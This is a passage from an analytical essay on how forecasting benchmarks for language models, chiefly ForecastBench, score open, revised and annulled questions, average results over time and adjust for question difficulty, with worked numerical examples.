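(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

ForecastBench used only the first part. It left out q(1 − q), which is the same for everyone who answers the question, so the differences between their scores are correct. But the scores are too low, because open questions look easier than they will turn out to be. The accurate forecaster's score of 0.086, for example, must rise to 0.21 by day 100. A new model with many open questions would therefore look better than an equally good older model whose questions have closed. Adding q(1 − q) to the score on each open question would correct this, and the data needed are already available.

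The correction still assumes that the market price is accurate. Karger and colleagues justify the method by noting that crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. That is a good argument for a question that resolves next week, but a weaker one for whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, a question that stays open for years with a price far from its final value.

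Scoring open questions against the crowd's forecast also favours models that agree with the crowd. Suppose the crowd says 20% and a model with better information says 70%. While the question is open and the crowd's forecast doesn't change, the model has a squared error of 0.25 and a model that copied the crowd has an error of zero. If the event happens, the better-informed model's final error is 0.09 and the copier's is 0.64, but by then the copier may have led the leaderboard for years. Paleka and colleagues similarly object that a system able to look up the current market could trivially match the benchmark's standard.

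Models do copy market prices. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Those prices were usually ten days old by the time forecasts were due, so the copies didn't perfectly match the current prices, but they would usually have scored very well on an open question.

ForecastBench seems to have stopped scoring open questions this way. Dominus reproduced the superforecasters' published market score, which was 75.6 on the Brier Index in August 2026, using only the 57 resolved questions among the 90 they answered. Murphy's formula for the adjusted score also uses the actual outcome. This evidence is indirect, but the two accounts agree.

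If so, the market half of the board has the early-resolution bias again. ForecastBench now subtracts the crowd's own Brier score on each question to adjust for difficulty, but that doesn't remove the bias. In the example, a crowd that correctly said 30% would score 0.49 on the 15 early questions. The accurate forecaster would tie with the crowd, while the exaggerator would appear to beat it by 0.33 but be 0.09 behind on day 100. How much this matters on the real board depends on how many of its resolved questions still had time to run, and the leaderboard shows only the total number resolved.

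### Weights from survival analysis

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know those patients survived at least that long, but not when they will die, and they call such cases *censored*. A standard correction in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the timing of events, is to weight each observed outcome by 1 divided by the probability of having been able to observe it.

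Suppose a benchmark has two rounds of 100 questions like those in the example, one released 100 days ago and the other 50 days ago. The older round has closed, with 30 questions resolved yes and 70 resolved no. In the newer round, 15 questions have resolved yes and 85 are still open. Scoring all resolved questions would count 45 yes and 70 no, a yes share of 39%.

An event in a question's first 50 days is visible in both rounds, so it gets a weight of 1. There are 30 of these, 15 from each round. A later event is visible only in the older round, which holds half the questions, so it gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and the 15 later events count as 30. Each no is also visible only in the older round, so the 70 nos count as 140. The weighted total is 60 yes and 140 no, or 30% yes, and the two forecasters' weighted scores are 0.21 and 0.30, as they should be.

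The weights rest on the assumption that newer questions resemble older ones. That is reasonable for patients in one trial but doubtful for questions about elections, wars and product launches. Lehmann similarly argues that survival analysis is only a partial analogy because its subjects usually belong to one population, while forecasting questions can concern unrelated events. Large weights also make the average unstable. If only a tenth of the questions were old enough to have closed, each question that resolved no would count ten times.

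Weighting fails before any round has closed, because the chance of having seen a no is zero and no weight can be calculated for it. Even in the two-round example, weighting adds only 15 early outcomes to the 100 that the deadline rule would have scored anyway. For a benchmark of mixed questions, that is a small gain for a strong assumption. Weights make more sense for dataset questions from a single series, if organisers want to use them at all.

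### Late, revised, wrong and annulled outcomes

Even after a deadline passes, the outcome may not be final. ForecastBench resolves dataset questions using the latest available data, so when an agency revises a statistic, a question can flip from yes to no after the model has been scored. Using the latest data makes the benchmark more accurate, but old scores can change. Freezing the data on a stated date, as the hurricane centre does with each season's record, keeps the scores fixed and lets other people reproduce them.

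Revised data is harder to handle in a backtest because the original figures may be gone. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a question about Enron's profits in 2000 might resolve differently in a backtest than it would have at the time.

The starting value in a question's prompt can also be out of date. ForecastBench's dataset questions ask whether a number will be higher than it was on the forecast date, but the prompt usually gives the value from ten days earlier. Murphy found that the two values can differ considerably, so a model that relies on the prompt's value may forecast against the wrong threshold.

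Some recorded outcomes are wrong. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents resolve their questions, then paid an expert forecaster to check a random 100. The expert found four errors. Two questions had the wrong yes-or-no answer, and two should have been annulled (cancelled without a result). Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. Paleka and colleagues report an error rate of 1–5% for an earlier system that resolved generated questions by web search. The expert took 13 minutes per question, so checking the whole set by hand would take about 325 hours.

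Errors at this rate can hide differences between good forecasters. Suppose 100 events never happen, but the benchmark wrongly records five of them as yes. A model that gave every event a 1% chance scores 0.049, and a model that gave every event a 10% chance scores 0.050. Without the errors, they would have scored 0.0001 and 0.01.

The logarithmic score suffers more, because one wrong outcome can cost a confident forecaster almost any amount. Paleka and colleagues show that when a fraction η of outcomes is wrong, a forecaster can improve its expected score by never going closer to 0 or 1 than:

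t = 2η / (1 + 2η)

For η = 5% this means keeping every forecast between about 9% and 91%. The result assumes that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in that case the gain is only about 0.005 on an average penalty of 0.55. It would be larger on a set full of near-certain questions. The logarithmic score is proper only for the outcomes the benchmark records, so a model can score better by hedging when those records contain errors.

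Even well-run platforms often annul questions. FutureSearch, the company where Bosse and colleagues work, says Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other faults. It also points to repeated disputes over how markets on Polymarket and Kalshi settled. Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their own questions needed annulling and present this as better than Metaculus's rate. But the estimate is based on three cases in 100, and its interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the two rates may be the same.

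Their AI agents annulled only five of the 1,499 questions. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro would have annulled none on their own, partly because they accepted search snippets without checking whether the question allowed the source. All five annulments came from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that broke ties when the Gemini agents disagreed. At a true annulment rate of 3.9%, about 58 questions should have been annulled, so roughly 50 were probably given an answer when they should not have been.

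Organisers should remove an annulled question for every forecaster, including from scores already published, and say why. This does no harm when the cause is unrelated to the event, as in one of the three cases in the expert's sample, where a US government shutdown had stopped the collection of the data. Annulling ambiguous questions is more of a problem because ambiguity can depend on the outcome. A question about whether two countries will sign a ceasefire is much more likely to end in dispute if they announce something just short of one than if nothing happens. If organisers annul the near misses and keep the clear nos, they are again choosing questions by their outcomes. Resolution criteria that cover partial cases, written before anyone forecasts, prevent more of this than any rule applied afterwards.

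## Over what period, and with what weights, should scores be averaged?

After organisers decide which outcomes count, they still have to combine thousands of squared errors into one score. A plain average weights every forecast equally, so the score depends mostly on the kind of question with the most forecasts. Human forecasting tournaments ran into this problem more than a decade ago.

### Averaging by day or by question

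From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a geopolitical forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation, or ACE. Competing teams had to forecast every open question every day. Some questions opened and closed within a week, while others stayed open for months. As Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, explain, the organisers averaged in two steps. They averaged a team's daily Brier scores within each question, then averaged those results across questions:

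question score = (1/n) × the sum of (f − o)² over the n days the question was open

overall score = (1/J) × the sum of the J question scores

Here f is the day's forecast and o is the outcome, 0 or 1. (ACE used Brier's original formula, so its own figures for yes-or-no questions are twice as large.)

Suppose two teams, North and South, answer one short question and one long one:

| | Days open | North | South |
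|---|---|---|---|
| Short question, average daily score | 10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Long question, average daily score | 190 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Two-step average, as in ACE | | 0.125 | 0.200 |
| One-step average over all 200 days | | 0.193 | 0.155 |

North wins under ACE's rule, and South wins under the one-step average. The one-step average gives the short question only 5% of the weight, because it supplies 10 of the 200 daily scores, so North's large lead on it has little effect. ACE's rule gives the short question half the weight, so one day on it counts as much as 19 days on the long question.

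ACE's rule has a cost when questions can close early. Take the kind of question used in the last section, with a 30% chance that an event happens within 100 days, spread evenly. If the event happens on day 5, the first day's forecast makes up a fifth of the question's score. If it never happens, that forecast makes up a hundredth. An error on day one therefore costs much more when the answer is yes. The average weight of the first day is 0.052 when the event happens and 0.01 when it doesn't, so the forecast with the best expected score is:

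(0.3 × 0.052) / (0.3 × 0.052 + 0.7 × 0.01) ≈ 69%

A team that believes the probability is 30% does best by starting at 69%. Sempere and Lawsen found the same kind of incentive on forecasting platforms. Organisers can remove it by dividing by the number of days the question was scheduled to run, which the outcome can't change. The one-step average barely has this problem, since one question closing early makes little difference to the total number of days.

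### Giving late forecasts more weight

In tournaments open to the public, people also choose when to start. If the organisers average a person's errors only from their first forecast onwards, someone who waits until the answer is nearly obvious gets an excellent score. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) compares several fixes. One fills each missing day with the average score of the people who did forecast, but latecomers still benefit because the crowd improves over time. Another fills missing days with the score for answering 50%, which is 0.25 on the scale used here.

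Their own proposal, the time-weighted Brier score, fills missing days in the same way and also makes errors count more as resolution approaches. In the linear version, day t has weight t:

score = sum of t × (f − o)² / sum of t

If weights rise linearly over a 90-day question, the last 30 days get 55% of the weight. Suppose the event happens. One forecaster says 90% for the first 45 days and 10% for the rest, and another does the reverse. An unweighted average gives both a Brier score of 0.41. Linear weighting gives 0.61 to the one who was right early and 0.21, a better score, to the one who was right late. Schuler and colleagues defend this by arguing that forecasting gets easier as information arrives, so someone who is right early and wrong late was probably lucky. They acknowledge that decisions often depend on early forecasts, but reply that lucky early forecasts won't help anyone consistently.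 That is partly right, but a government deciding whether to evacuate an embassy still needs the early forecast.

Schuler and colleagues tested the scores on simulated tournaments, each with 200 forecasters and 10 questions over 90 days. All the scores that accounted for timing tracked the forecasters' true skill better than the ordinary Brier score did, and the linear and square-root weightings were among the most consistent. However, they had assumed that skilled forecasters start earlier and update more often. When they removed the links between skill and these habits, the time-weighted scores lost their advantage.

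They then used 414,168 scores for 9,694 people on 498 questions from the Good Judgment Project, one of the ACE teams. Filling in the missing days made a large difference to the scores, but weighting the days made almost none. Regressing the ordinary Brier score on the other scores, or the reverse, gave coefficients of only 0.63 to 0.69, compared with 0.99 between the linear time-weighted score and its unweighted counterpart. The case for making linear weights the new default is thin, because it rests mainly on their giving slightly better scores to superforecasters, who had earned that title through earlier forecasting scores.

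The choice of average changed one practical conclusion. Short training courses and teamwork improved people's ordinary Brier scores but were not linked to any of the scores that accounted for timing.

Rising weights also make the early-closing problem worse. If linear weights are divided by their sum over the days a question was actually open, the first-day forecast with the best expected score for the 30% event is about 98%. The simulated questions all ran their full length, so this effect couldn't appear in the simulation.

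A benchmark for language models can avoid the waiting problem by setting the forecast dates itself. ForecastBench collects all of a round's forecasts on the same date, so the closest thing to a late start is a missing answer. It now fills missing answers with 50%, according to Dominus, and requires 95% coverage to appear on the leaderboard. At launch it filled missing market answers with the crowd's forecast, which Karger and colleagues admitted some people might find too generous.

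*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that is closer to ACE. It takes events from prediction markets and schedules several forecasts for each one before it resolves, giving every model the same news and prices each time. Yang and colleagues found that models take in new information more slowly than markets do as resolution nears, so weighting the last days heavily would tend to favour the market over the models. Whether to average in one step or two also matters here, because Prophet Arena's 1,367 resolved events contained 72,136 yes-or-no markets, about 53 per event. Averaging over all the markets in one step would let a few events with hundreds of possible answers dominate the score.

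### Are distant events harder to predict?

*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, analyzes roughly 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, another public forecasting site. Across all forecasts, horizon and Brier score were almost uncorrelated (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook). Comparing whole questions gave correlations of −0.01 and −0.05, so if anything the longer questions had slightly better scores. Within a single question, however, later forecasts were generally more accurate than earlier ones on both sites.

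Both results can hold because people ask different things about next week and about the next decade. Suppose a site has two kinds of question. Share-price questions are close to coin tosses at any horizon. Questions about slow changes, such as whether a country will abolish its monarchy, are easy even a year ahead. These scores are invented for illustration:

| | Share-price questions | Slow-change questions | Average over the mix |
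|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days ahead | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.194 (80% share prices) |
| 365 days ahead | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.114 (20% share prices) |

Each kind gets harder with distance, yet the year-ahead average looks much better because most of its questions are easy ones.

Early resolution also makes the results harder to interpret, because niplav measured horizons to the moment a question resolved, so forecasts of events that happened early count as short-range. The data are also a poor guide to how far ahead anyone can forecast. niplav's estimates of the horizon at which forecasts become no better than chance ranged from less than a day to about 10²¹ years, depending on the fitted curve and the comparison.

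A model with a better average on long-horizon questions may just have had easier questions. A fair test uses forecasts of the same question at several horizons, as ForecastBench does with its dataset questions. Market questions get one forecast each, so the effect of horizon is hard to separate from the effect of subject.

### The weights inside ForecastBench's average

Bastani and colleagues give market and dataset questions equal weight, however many of each have resolved. Dominus counted 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions in the superforecasters' score in August 2026, so each market question counted as much as about nine dataset questions. If every forecast had counted equally, market questions would have made up a tenth of the score instead of half.

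The 521 must also be mostly the same questions counted at several horizons. The superforecasters answered 200 questions, 90 from markets and 110 from datasets. Five horizons had come due by then, and 110 × 5 is 550, close to 521. A forecaster who misjudges the trend in one series can lose points five times for the same mistake.

Weighting the dataset and market scores equally is still a sensible choice. A full round includes up to 2,000 dataset forecasts but only 250 market forecasts, so an average over all forecasts would be close to the dataset score. The drawback of equal weighting is that half the result depends on the smaller market sample, which is more affected by luck.

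How questions are sampled also affects their weight in the average. At launch, ForecastBench was designed to draw equally from each source, although its question bank held 18 questions from the RAND Forecasting Initiative and 915 from Polymarket. Any single RAND question was therefore much more likely to enter a round than any single Polymarket question.

The mix of horizons also changes as rounds get older. After ten days, only the 7-day forecasts from a round have come due. After a year, the 30-, 90-, 180- and 365-day forecasts have joined them. The table gives the average horizon of an entry's resolved dataset forecasts, in days, assuming a round every two weeks and all eight horizons for each question:

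| Days since first forecast | Entry that answered one round | Entry that answers every round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 50 | 19 | 15 |
| 200 | 77 | 42 |
| 400 | 134 | 72 |
| 750 | 134 | 107 |

The superforecasters, who answered one round in July 2024, are now in the last row of the first column. A program that entered every round and has just reached the tournament board is in the second row of the other column. On the dataset half, the leaderboard compares the superforecasters' forecasts, made on average four and a half months ahead, with the program's, made about two weeks ahead. Difficulty adjustment can account for longer-range forecasts being harder, but it can't show how the new program would do a year ahead.

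Published scores can change even when nothing about the forecaster has. Between 9 April and 10 August 2026, the superforecasters' market score on the Brier Index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts dated from 2024. Dominus traced the fall to how ForecastBench calculates the score. ForecastBench takes the forecaster's error relative to the crowd on the same questions, which stayed at −0.0173, and adds the crowd's average error over *all* resolved market questions in the pool. That average rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as more questions resolved. This change distorts comparisons between April and August scores, but not between scores published on the same day.

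### Fifty days, or ten

ForecastBench bases its 50-day wait for the tournament board on the Forecasting Research Institute's analysis of ranking stability, which Dominus summarises. Agreement between early and later market rankings levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 would be an identical order. About 70% of the top quarter stays there after 50 days, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The wait therefore removes a lot of the noise in the rankings, but not all of it.

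A program needs only 225 resolved dataset questions to appear on the preliminary board. In the first ten days these must all be 7-day forecasts, so its first score there measures how well it predicts data series one week ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute says its stability analysis suggests that these early results are robust.

Three of the four Google DeepMind entries that were above the superforecaster median in March 2026 had dropped below it by mid-April, which casts some doubt on the March placings. Good Judgment blamed noise, which is quite possible. But newly resolved questions can also change the mix of horizons, and a program that is excellent a week ahead may be only good a month ahead. Readers can't tell from a single combined score which explanation is right. By July, 17 entries were above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, so the March placings may have been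 premature but right about the trend.

### Cumulative averages, rolling windows and separate tables

A *cumulative average* uses every resolved forecast since an entry began. It has the largest sample and changes slowly, but it hides changes in accuracy. Yang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which language models' accuracy declined as the events moved further into the future, even when the models could look up news. If a model averages 0.12 in its first year and 0.18 in its second, with about as many forecasts in each, its cumulative average is 0.15, which doesn't match either year.

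Old results can also mislead readers about how a model will do next. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) used benchmark results from earlier months or years to predict the next period's results. A plain mean of all past results did substantially worse than methods that used the dates, such as extending a linear trend or exponential smoothing, which gives recent results more weight. In a forecasting benchmark, though, scores may fall because the questions got harder, so organisers should correct for difficulty before inferring a trend.

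A *rolling window* uses only recent results, and its effect depends on which date defines "recent". If the window covers forecasts *made* in the last six months, it can never include a year-ahead forecast, because none will have resolved yet. If it covers forecasts that *resolved* in the last 90 days, it can include long horizons, and an entry that has answered every round for a few years has about six rounds at each horizon up to a year. A newer entry in the same window still has mostly short-horizon forecasts. The window also drops forecasters who took part only once. The superforecasters' 365-day dataset forecasts resolved in July 2025, and their next ones won't resolve until July 2027, so their 2024 round would currently contribute nothing to the dataset half.

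*Separate tables by horizon*, which weather services use, show scores at each horizon instead of combining them into one average. The three copies of one program in the first section would correctly tie at every horizon they shared. But each table has fewer questions, and the year-ahead table contains only models that are at least a year old, many of them retired. Companies also get more chances to announce a first place. Readers looking for the best forecaster overall would have to weigh the tables against each other, and they could reasonably reach different answers.

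ACE's two steps can combine the tables without letting the mix change. For the dataset half, organisers would average the scores within each horizon, then average across horizons with weights fixed in advance. They would compare two entries only on the horizons both had reached. Under this rule, the year-old and two-month-old copies in the first section's example would both score 0.125 on the two horizons they shared.

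## How can forecasters who answered different questions be compared?

A benchmark can compare forecasters who answered different questions by scoring them only on the questions they share, as hurricane forecasters do, or by estimating how hard each question was and adjusting the scores to account for it. ForecastBench uses the second method.

Scores depend far more on the question than on the forecaster. Murphy ran 12 versions of a forecasting program on 400 ForecastBench questions. Differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between versions accounted for 3%. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) reports a similar split for seven language models on ForecastBench questions, with 77% from questions and 3.2% from models. Seven models are too few to estimate the 3.2% precisely, but a model's raw average score depends mostly on which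 questions it answered.

### Comparing on shared questions

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses the shared-question method on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket. For each pair of models, it averages the difference between their Brier scores on the questions both answered. It estimates the uncertainty in that average with a bootstrap, which recalculates the average on many random resamples of the questions. Because this is a backtest, every model could attempt every question, so the shared sets stay large.

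On a live benchmark, forecasters share fewer questions, but comparing them only on those questions can change the result a lot. Murphy's program answered the market questions from two ForecastBench rounds and scored 83.8 on the Brier Index, where higher is better. Foresight-32B, which entered only the later round, scored 81.0, or 2.8 points lower. On that round alone, Murphy's program scored 86.7, which widened the gap to 5.7 points. Grok 4.20, which entered only the earlier round, trailed by 4.3 points overall but by 1.9 on the questions it shared with Murphy's program, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

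Pairwise comparison becomes unwieldy on a big leaderboard. Dominus counted 273 entries on ForecastBench's tournament board in August 2026, which makes 37,128 pairs. If each pair shares a different set of questions, the results can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Scoring everyone on the same questions would avoid this, but no question was answered by everyone. The superforecasters answered one round in July 2024, before most current models existed.

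### Estimating how hard each question was

The simplest correction is to subtract the average score on each question from every forecaster's score on it. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) does this for multiple-choice questions, so a negative result means that a system did better than the average system that answered. The weakness of this correction is that the average depends on which systems answered.

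Suppose a forecaster called Bridge answered four questions. Two others, Older and Newer, each answered some of them, with none in common. The numbers are Brier scores, so lower is better.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | – | – | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.265 |
| Bridge | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.185 |
| Newer | 0.06 | 0.11 | – | – | 0.085 |

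Newer did worse than Bridge by 0.02 on both questions they shared, and Older did better than Bridge by 0.04 on both of theirs. The sensible order is therefore Older, Bridge, Newer, with 0.06 between Older and Newer, even though the raw averages put Newer far ahead and Older last.

Subtracting the question averages (0.05, 0.10, 0.23 and 0.34) gives −0.02 for Older, +0.005 for Bridge and +0.01 for Newer. The order is right, but the gap between Older and Newer is only 0.03, half what it should be. Each average includes the forecaster's own score, which pulls every result towards zero.

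A *two-way fixed effects model* removes this distortion. It treats each score as a sum:

score = forecaster effect + question effect + error

The forecaster effect is how much better or worse a forecaster does than others on the same question, and the question effect is the question's difficulty. The error is the part of the score left over after the two effects. Fitting the model means choosing the effects that minimize the sum of squared errors.

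Murphy describes an iterative procedure that does this. It starts by treating all forecasters as equally good, so a question's difficulty is just its average score. It uses those difficulties to estimate the forecaster effects, which gives the results above. It then recalculates each question's difficulty, adjusting for the skill of the forecasters who answered it, and uses the new difficulties to update the forecaster effects. The gap between Older and Newer is 0.03 after one pass, 0.045 after two and 0.0525 after three, and it settles at 0.06.

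The model fixes only the differences between forecasters, because adding 0.1 to every forecaster effect and taking 0.1 from every question effect would fit equally well. To get back to a familiar scale, ForecastBench subtracts each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score and adds the average difficulty of the whole pool:

adjusted score = average of (score − question difficulty) + average difficulty of all questions

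With Bridge as the zero point, the average difficulty in the example is 0.185. The adjusted scores are 0.145 for Older, 0.185 for Bridge and 0.205 for Newer. These are the scores the three would have got if they had answered all four questions and kept the same advantages. A forecaster who says 50% to everything still gets 0.25, as under the raw score.

### ForecastBench's version

ForecastBench uses the two-way model for dataset questions. For market questions on the tournament board, it sets a question's difficulty to the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the market price was 20% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.64. A forecaster that gave 30% has a squared error of 0.49, so its adjusted score is −0.15 before the average difficulty is added back.

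According to Dominus, the institute reasons that a forecaster should rank above the market only by outperforming it. Tournament entrants can search the web and look up current prices, so the price on the due date is a fair standard for them. Models on the baseline board have neither tools nor prices, so the two-way model also estimates the difficulty of their market questions. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline board.

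A difficulty estimate based on the market price has the advantage of being stable. Dominus compared the institute's published files on five consecutive days in August 2026. None of the 2,987 market questions changed difficulty on the tournament board, but all of them did on the baseline board, because each new outcome or entrant there changes the whole fit.

Neither correction changes the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions, because each subtracts the same amount from everyone's score on a given question. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) confirms this in 25 ForecastBench rounds, where ranking by advantage over the market matched ranking by raw Brier score every time. The corrections matter only when comparing forecasters who answered different questions, so their assumptions need checking for those comparisons.

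One assumption of the statistical model is that a forecaster's ability stays the same over time. Language models without web search violate it because their information becomes outdated. In the example, suppose Bridge answered Older's questions when it was new and Newer's questions a year later, and its errors had grown by 0.03 in between. The statistical model can't separate Bridge getting worse from the questions getting harder, so it would overestimate both the difficulty of Newer's questions and Newer's performance by 0.03. The true gap between Older and Newer would be 0.09, not 0.06.

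ForecastBench therefore drops models from difficulty estimation once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. This only partly solves the problem, since a model can lose a good deal of accuracy within a year. The rule doesn't affect market questions on the tournament board, because their difficulty is estimated from the market price.

### Chains of intermediate models

Older and Newer have no questions in common, so they can be compared only through Bridge. Older beat Bridge by 0.04 and Newer lost to Bridge by 0.02, which puts Older 0.06 ahead of Newer. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that their 2025 comparison of GPT-4.5 with the superforecasters relied entirely on intermediate models, and that rankings become less certain as forecasters share fewer questions.

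The uncertainty grows with every link in the chain. If the difference between two neighbours has a standard error of 0.01, the standard error is 0.014 across two links and 0.022 across five. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was 0.02. Having many models at each link, as ForecastBench does, reduces this random error but not an error that all the models share, such as the effect of ageing. If every link favours the newer side by 0.005, the error over four links is 0.02 however many models there are.

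The one-year rule also makes the chain longer. A model released six months after its training cutoff can serve as a link for only about six months, so connecting July 2024 to the summer of 2026 takes several models in sequence. Keeping older models would shorten the chain but increase the number of stale forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rightly objects that the extrapolation becomes less reliable each month. The best remedy is to have the human forecasters answer new questions, and the institute has announced another superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

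Market questions don't need a chain of models, because forecasters in every round can be compared with the market price. This assumes that market prices are as accurate in 2026 as they were in 2024. If prices became 0.01 more accurate, perhaps because more people traded, an equally skilled new forecaster would look 0.01 worse. That error would be more than half of the superforecasters' 0.0173 advantage over the market.

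In Murphy's results, the choice of link reverses the order of two forecasters. Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B entered different rounds, with 100 market questions each. Grok trailed Murphy's program by 1.9 points and Foresight trailed it by 5.7, so Grok is ahead by 3.8 if the program is the link. Foresight trailed the market price by 0.6 and Grok trailed it by 1.9, so Foresight is ahead by 1.3 if the market price is the link. Neither gap to the market was statistically significant, and a single link with 100 questions on each side is weak evidence. Still, a reader shown only one of these comparisons would not know that the other gives the opposite order.

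### Does the adjustment find the right order?

The Forecasting Research Institute tested its method by simulation, where the true order of the forecasters is known. Dominus reports the results as Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and equal 1 when they are identical. The last column converts each correlation into the typical (root-mean-square) number of places a forecaster moves between the two rankings on a leaderboard of 100.

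| Method | Correlation with the true ranking | Typical displacement (places) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 | 12 |
| Peer score | 0.81 | 18 |
| Brier skill score | 0.78 | 19 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 | 24 |

The adjustment halves the raw score's ranking error, but an error of 12 places still matters to a company that wants to know whether it is third or tenth. The simulations included samples of questions where the market's errors were an unusually poor guide to how hard forecasters found the questions, and samples where they were an unusually good guide. This tests the weakest part of the market adjustment, but not how well a long chain of ageing models works.

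Dominus checked the market adjustment on 423,396 real forecasts. Subtracting the market's error assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on hard and easy questions. Under that assumption, if the market's error is 0.10 higher on one question than on another, a forecaster's error should be 0.10 higher too. Dominus found that the average forecaster's error rises by only 0.067, a *pass-through* of 0.67. The adjustment therefore gives too much credit to forecasters who drew hard questions.

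The fault is clearest with a program that says 50% to everything. Its error is 0.25 on every question, so it ends up 0.19 behind the market on questions where the market's average error is 0.06, but 0.15 behind where the market's average error is 0.10. It scores 0.04 better on the second set only because those questions are harder. Any entry that stays closer to 50% than the market does will show a weaker version of this effect, which probably accounts for part of the shortfall in pass-through.

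The superforecasters got harder questions. The market's average error was 0.100 on their 57 resolved questions, compared with 0.077 on the whole pool. If the superforecasters behaved like the average entry, about 0.008 of their 0.0173 advantage would be an artefact of the adjustment.

Dominus argues that strong forecasters' advantage over the market varies less across questions than the average entry's. When Dominus grouped the questions by how far the market price was from 50%, the average entry's advantage differed by 0.035 between the extreme groups. Among the 90 entries that beat the market or could not be distinguished from it, the advantage differed by only 0.013. When Dominus used those 90 entries to correct for the superforecasters' mix of questions, the superforecasters' advantage rose from 0.0173 to 0.0179. That makes a large artefact less likely, but the groups are coarse, and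 half of all questions fall in the group with prices nearest 0% or 100%. The groups are also based on how uncertain the market was beforehand, while the adjustment subtracts how wrong the market turned out to be.

### The Brier Index and its moving scale

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has published its adjusted Brier scores, B, as a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √B). The superforecasters' adjusted Brier score that month, 0.086, became 70.6. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that a person who said 70.6% for every event that happened and 29.4% for every event that didn't would earn the same index. The index is not the share of questions answered correctly, because someone who said 51% for every event that happened and 49% for the rest would be on the right side every time and score 51.

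The square root is also why the index is not strictly proper, as the first section mentioned. A very good average raises the index slightly more than an equally bad one lowers it. Forecasters can therefore slightly raise their expected index by exaggerating a little, which makes their average more variable.

Because the index uses a square root, the same improvement in Brier score adds more points when the score is already good. Improving a Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24 adds 1 point to the index, and improving it from 0.05 to 0.04 adds 2.4. A trend that is linear on one scale is therefore curved on the other. When the institute switched scales, its projected date for language models to match the superforecasters moved from March to May 2027, though no forecast had changed.

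The order of averaging and conversion also matters. ForecastBench averages the market and dataset Brier scores and then converts the result, while Murphy converts each score and then averages. Murphy's program gets 73.3 by Murphy's method, but the same forecasts would get about 71.2 by ForecastBench's. That gap of about 2.1 points is nearly as large as the superforecasters' 2.7-point lead over the best model in March 2026, so a reader who mixed figures from the two sources could easily mistake a difference in arithmetic for a difference in skill.

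The published market score also depends on the average difficulty that ForecastBench adds back, which changes as more questions resolve. As the last section described, Dominus concluded that this change lowered the superforecasters' market score from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August.

The explanation comes from one pseudonymous writer, Dominus, but other records support it. Good Judgment quoted 80.3 in mid-April, and the 20 April leaderboard, which Murphy reproduces, shows the same figure. The institute's overall figures moved in the same direction, but by less. The superforecasters' adjusted Brier score was 0.081 when Bastani and colleagues wrote in 2025 and 0.086 in March 2026, although a few more of the superforecasters' questions may have resolved in between.

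Adding the same constant to everyone's market score doesn't change the ranking on any one day. It does change the gaps between index scores, because the square root in the index shrinks them as the constant rises. The superforecasters were 4.0 points above the market price in April and 3.3 in August, with the same forecasts on the same questions. Comparing the superforecasters' April score with the best AI entry's August score of 76.6 would put the superforecasters nearly four points ahead, but on the August leaderboard they were one point behind.

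Dominus recommends quoting each score relative to the market. The superforecasters' relative score stayed at −0.0173. The institute could also fix the constant once a year and announce each change. Either would be easy, since the institute already publishes the data.

### Peer scores and item response models

The *peer score*, used by the forecasting platform Metaculus, measures a forecaster against the other people who answered the same question. For one forecast it is:

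100 × (ln p − ln g)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and g is the geometric mean of the probabilities everyone else gave it. Someone who gave 80% when the others averaged 50% scores 100 × ln(0.8/0.5) = 47. A hard question lowers everyone's probabilities, so its difficulty largely cancels out.

Peer scores depend on how good the other forecasters are. A model that was far ahead of its rivals in 2024 would have earned high peer scores, while a better model in 2026 might score around zero because its rivals are better too. The two-way model adjusts for the strength of the other forecasters. This difference matters little in a tournament with a stable group of entrants, but it matters more in a benchmark that runs for years, because the entrants keep getting better.

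*Item response models* come from school testing, where pupils often sit different but overlapping sets of questions. The standard version gives the chance that a pupil answers a question correctly as:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

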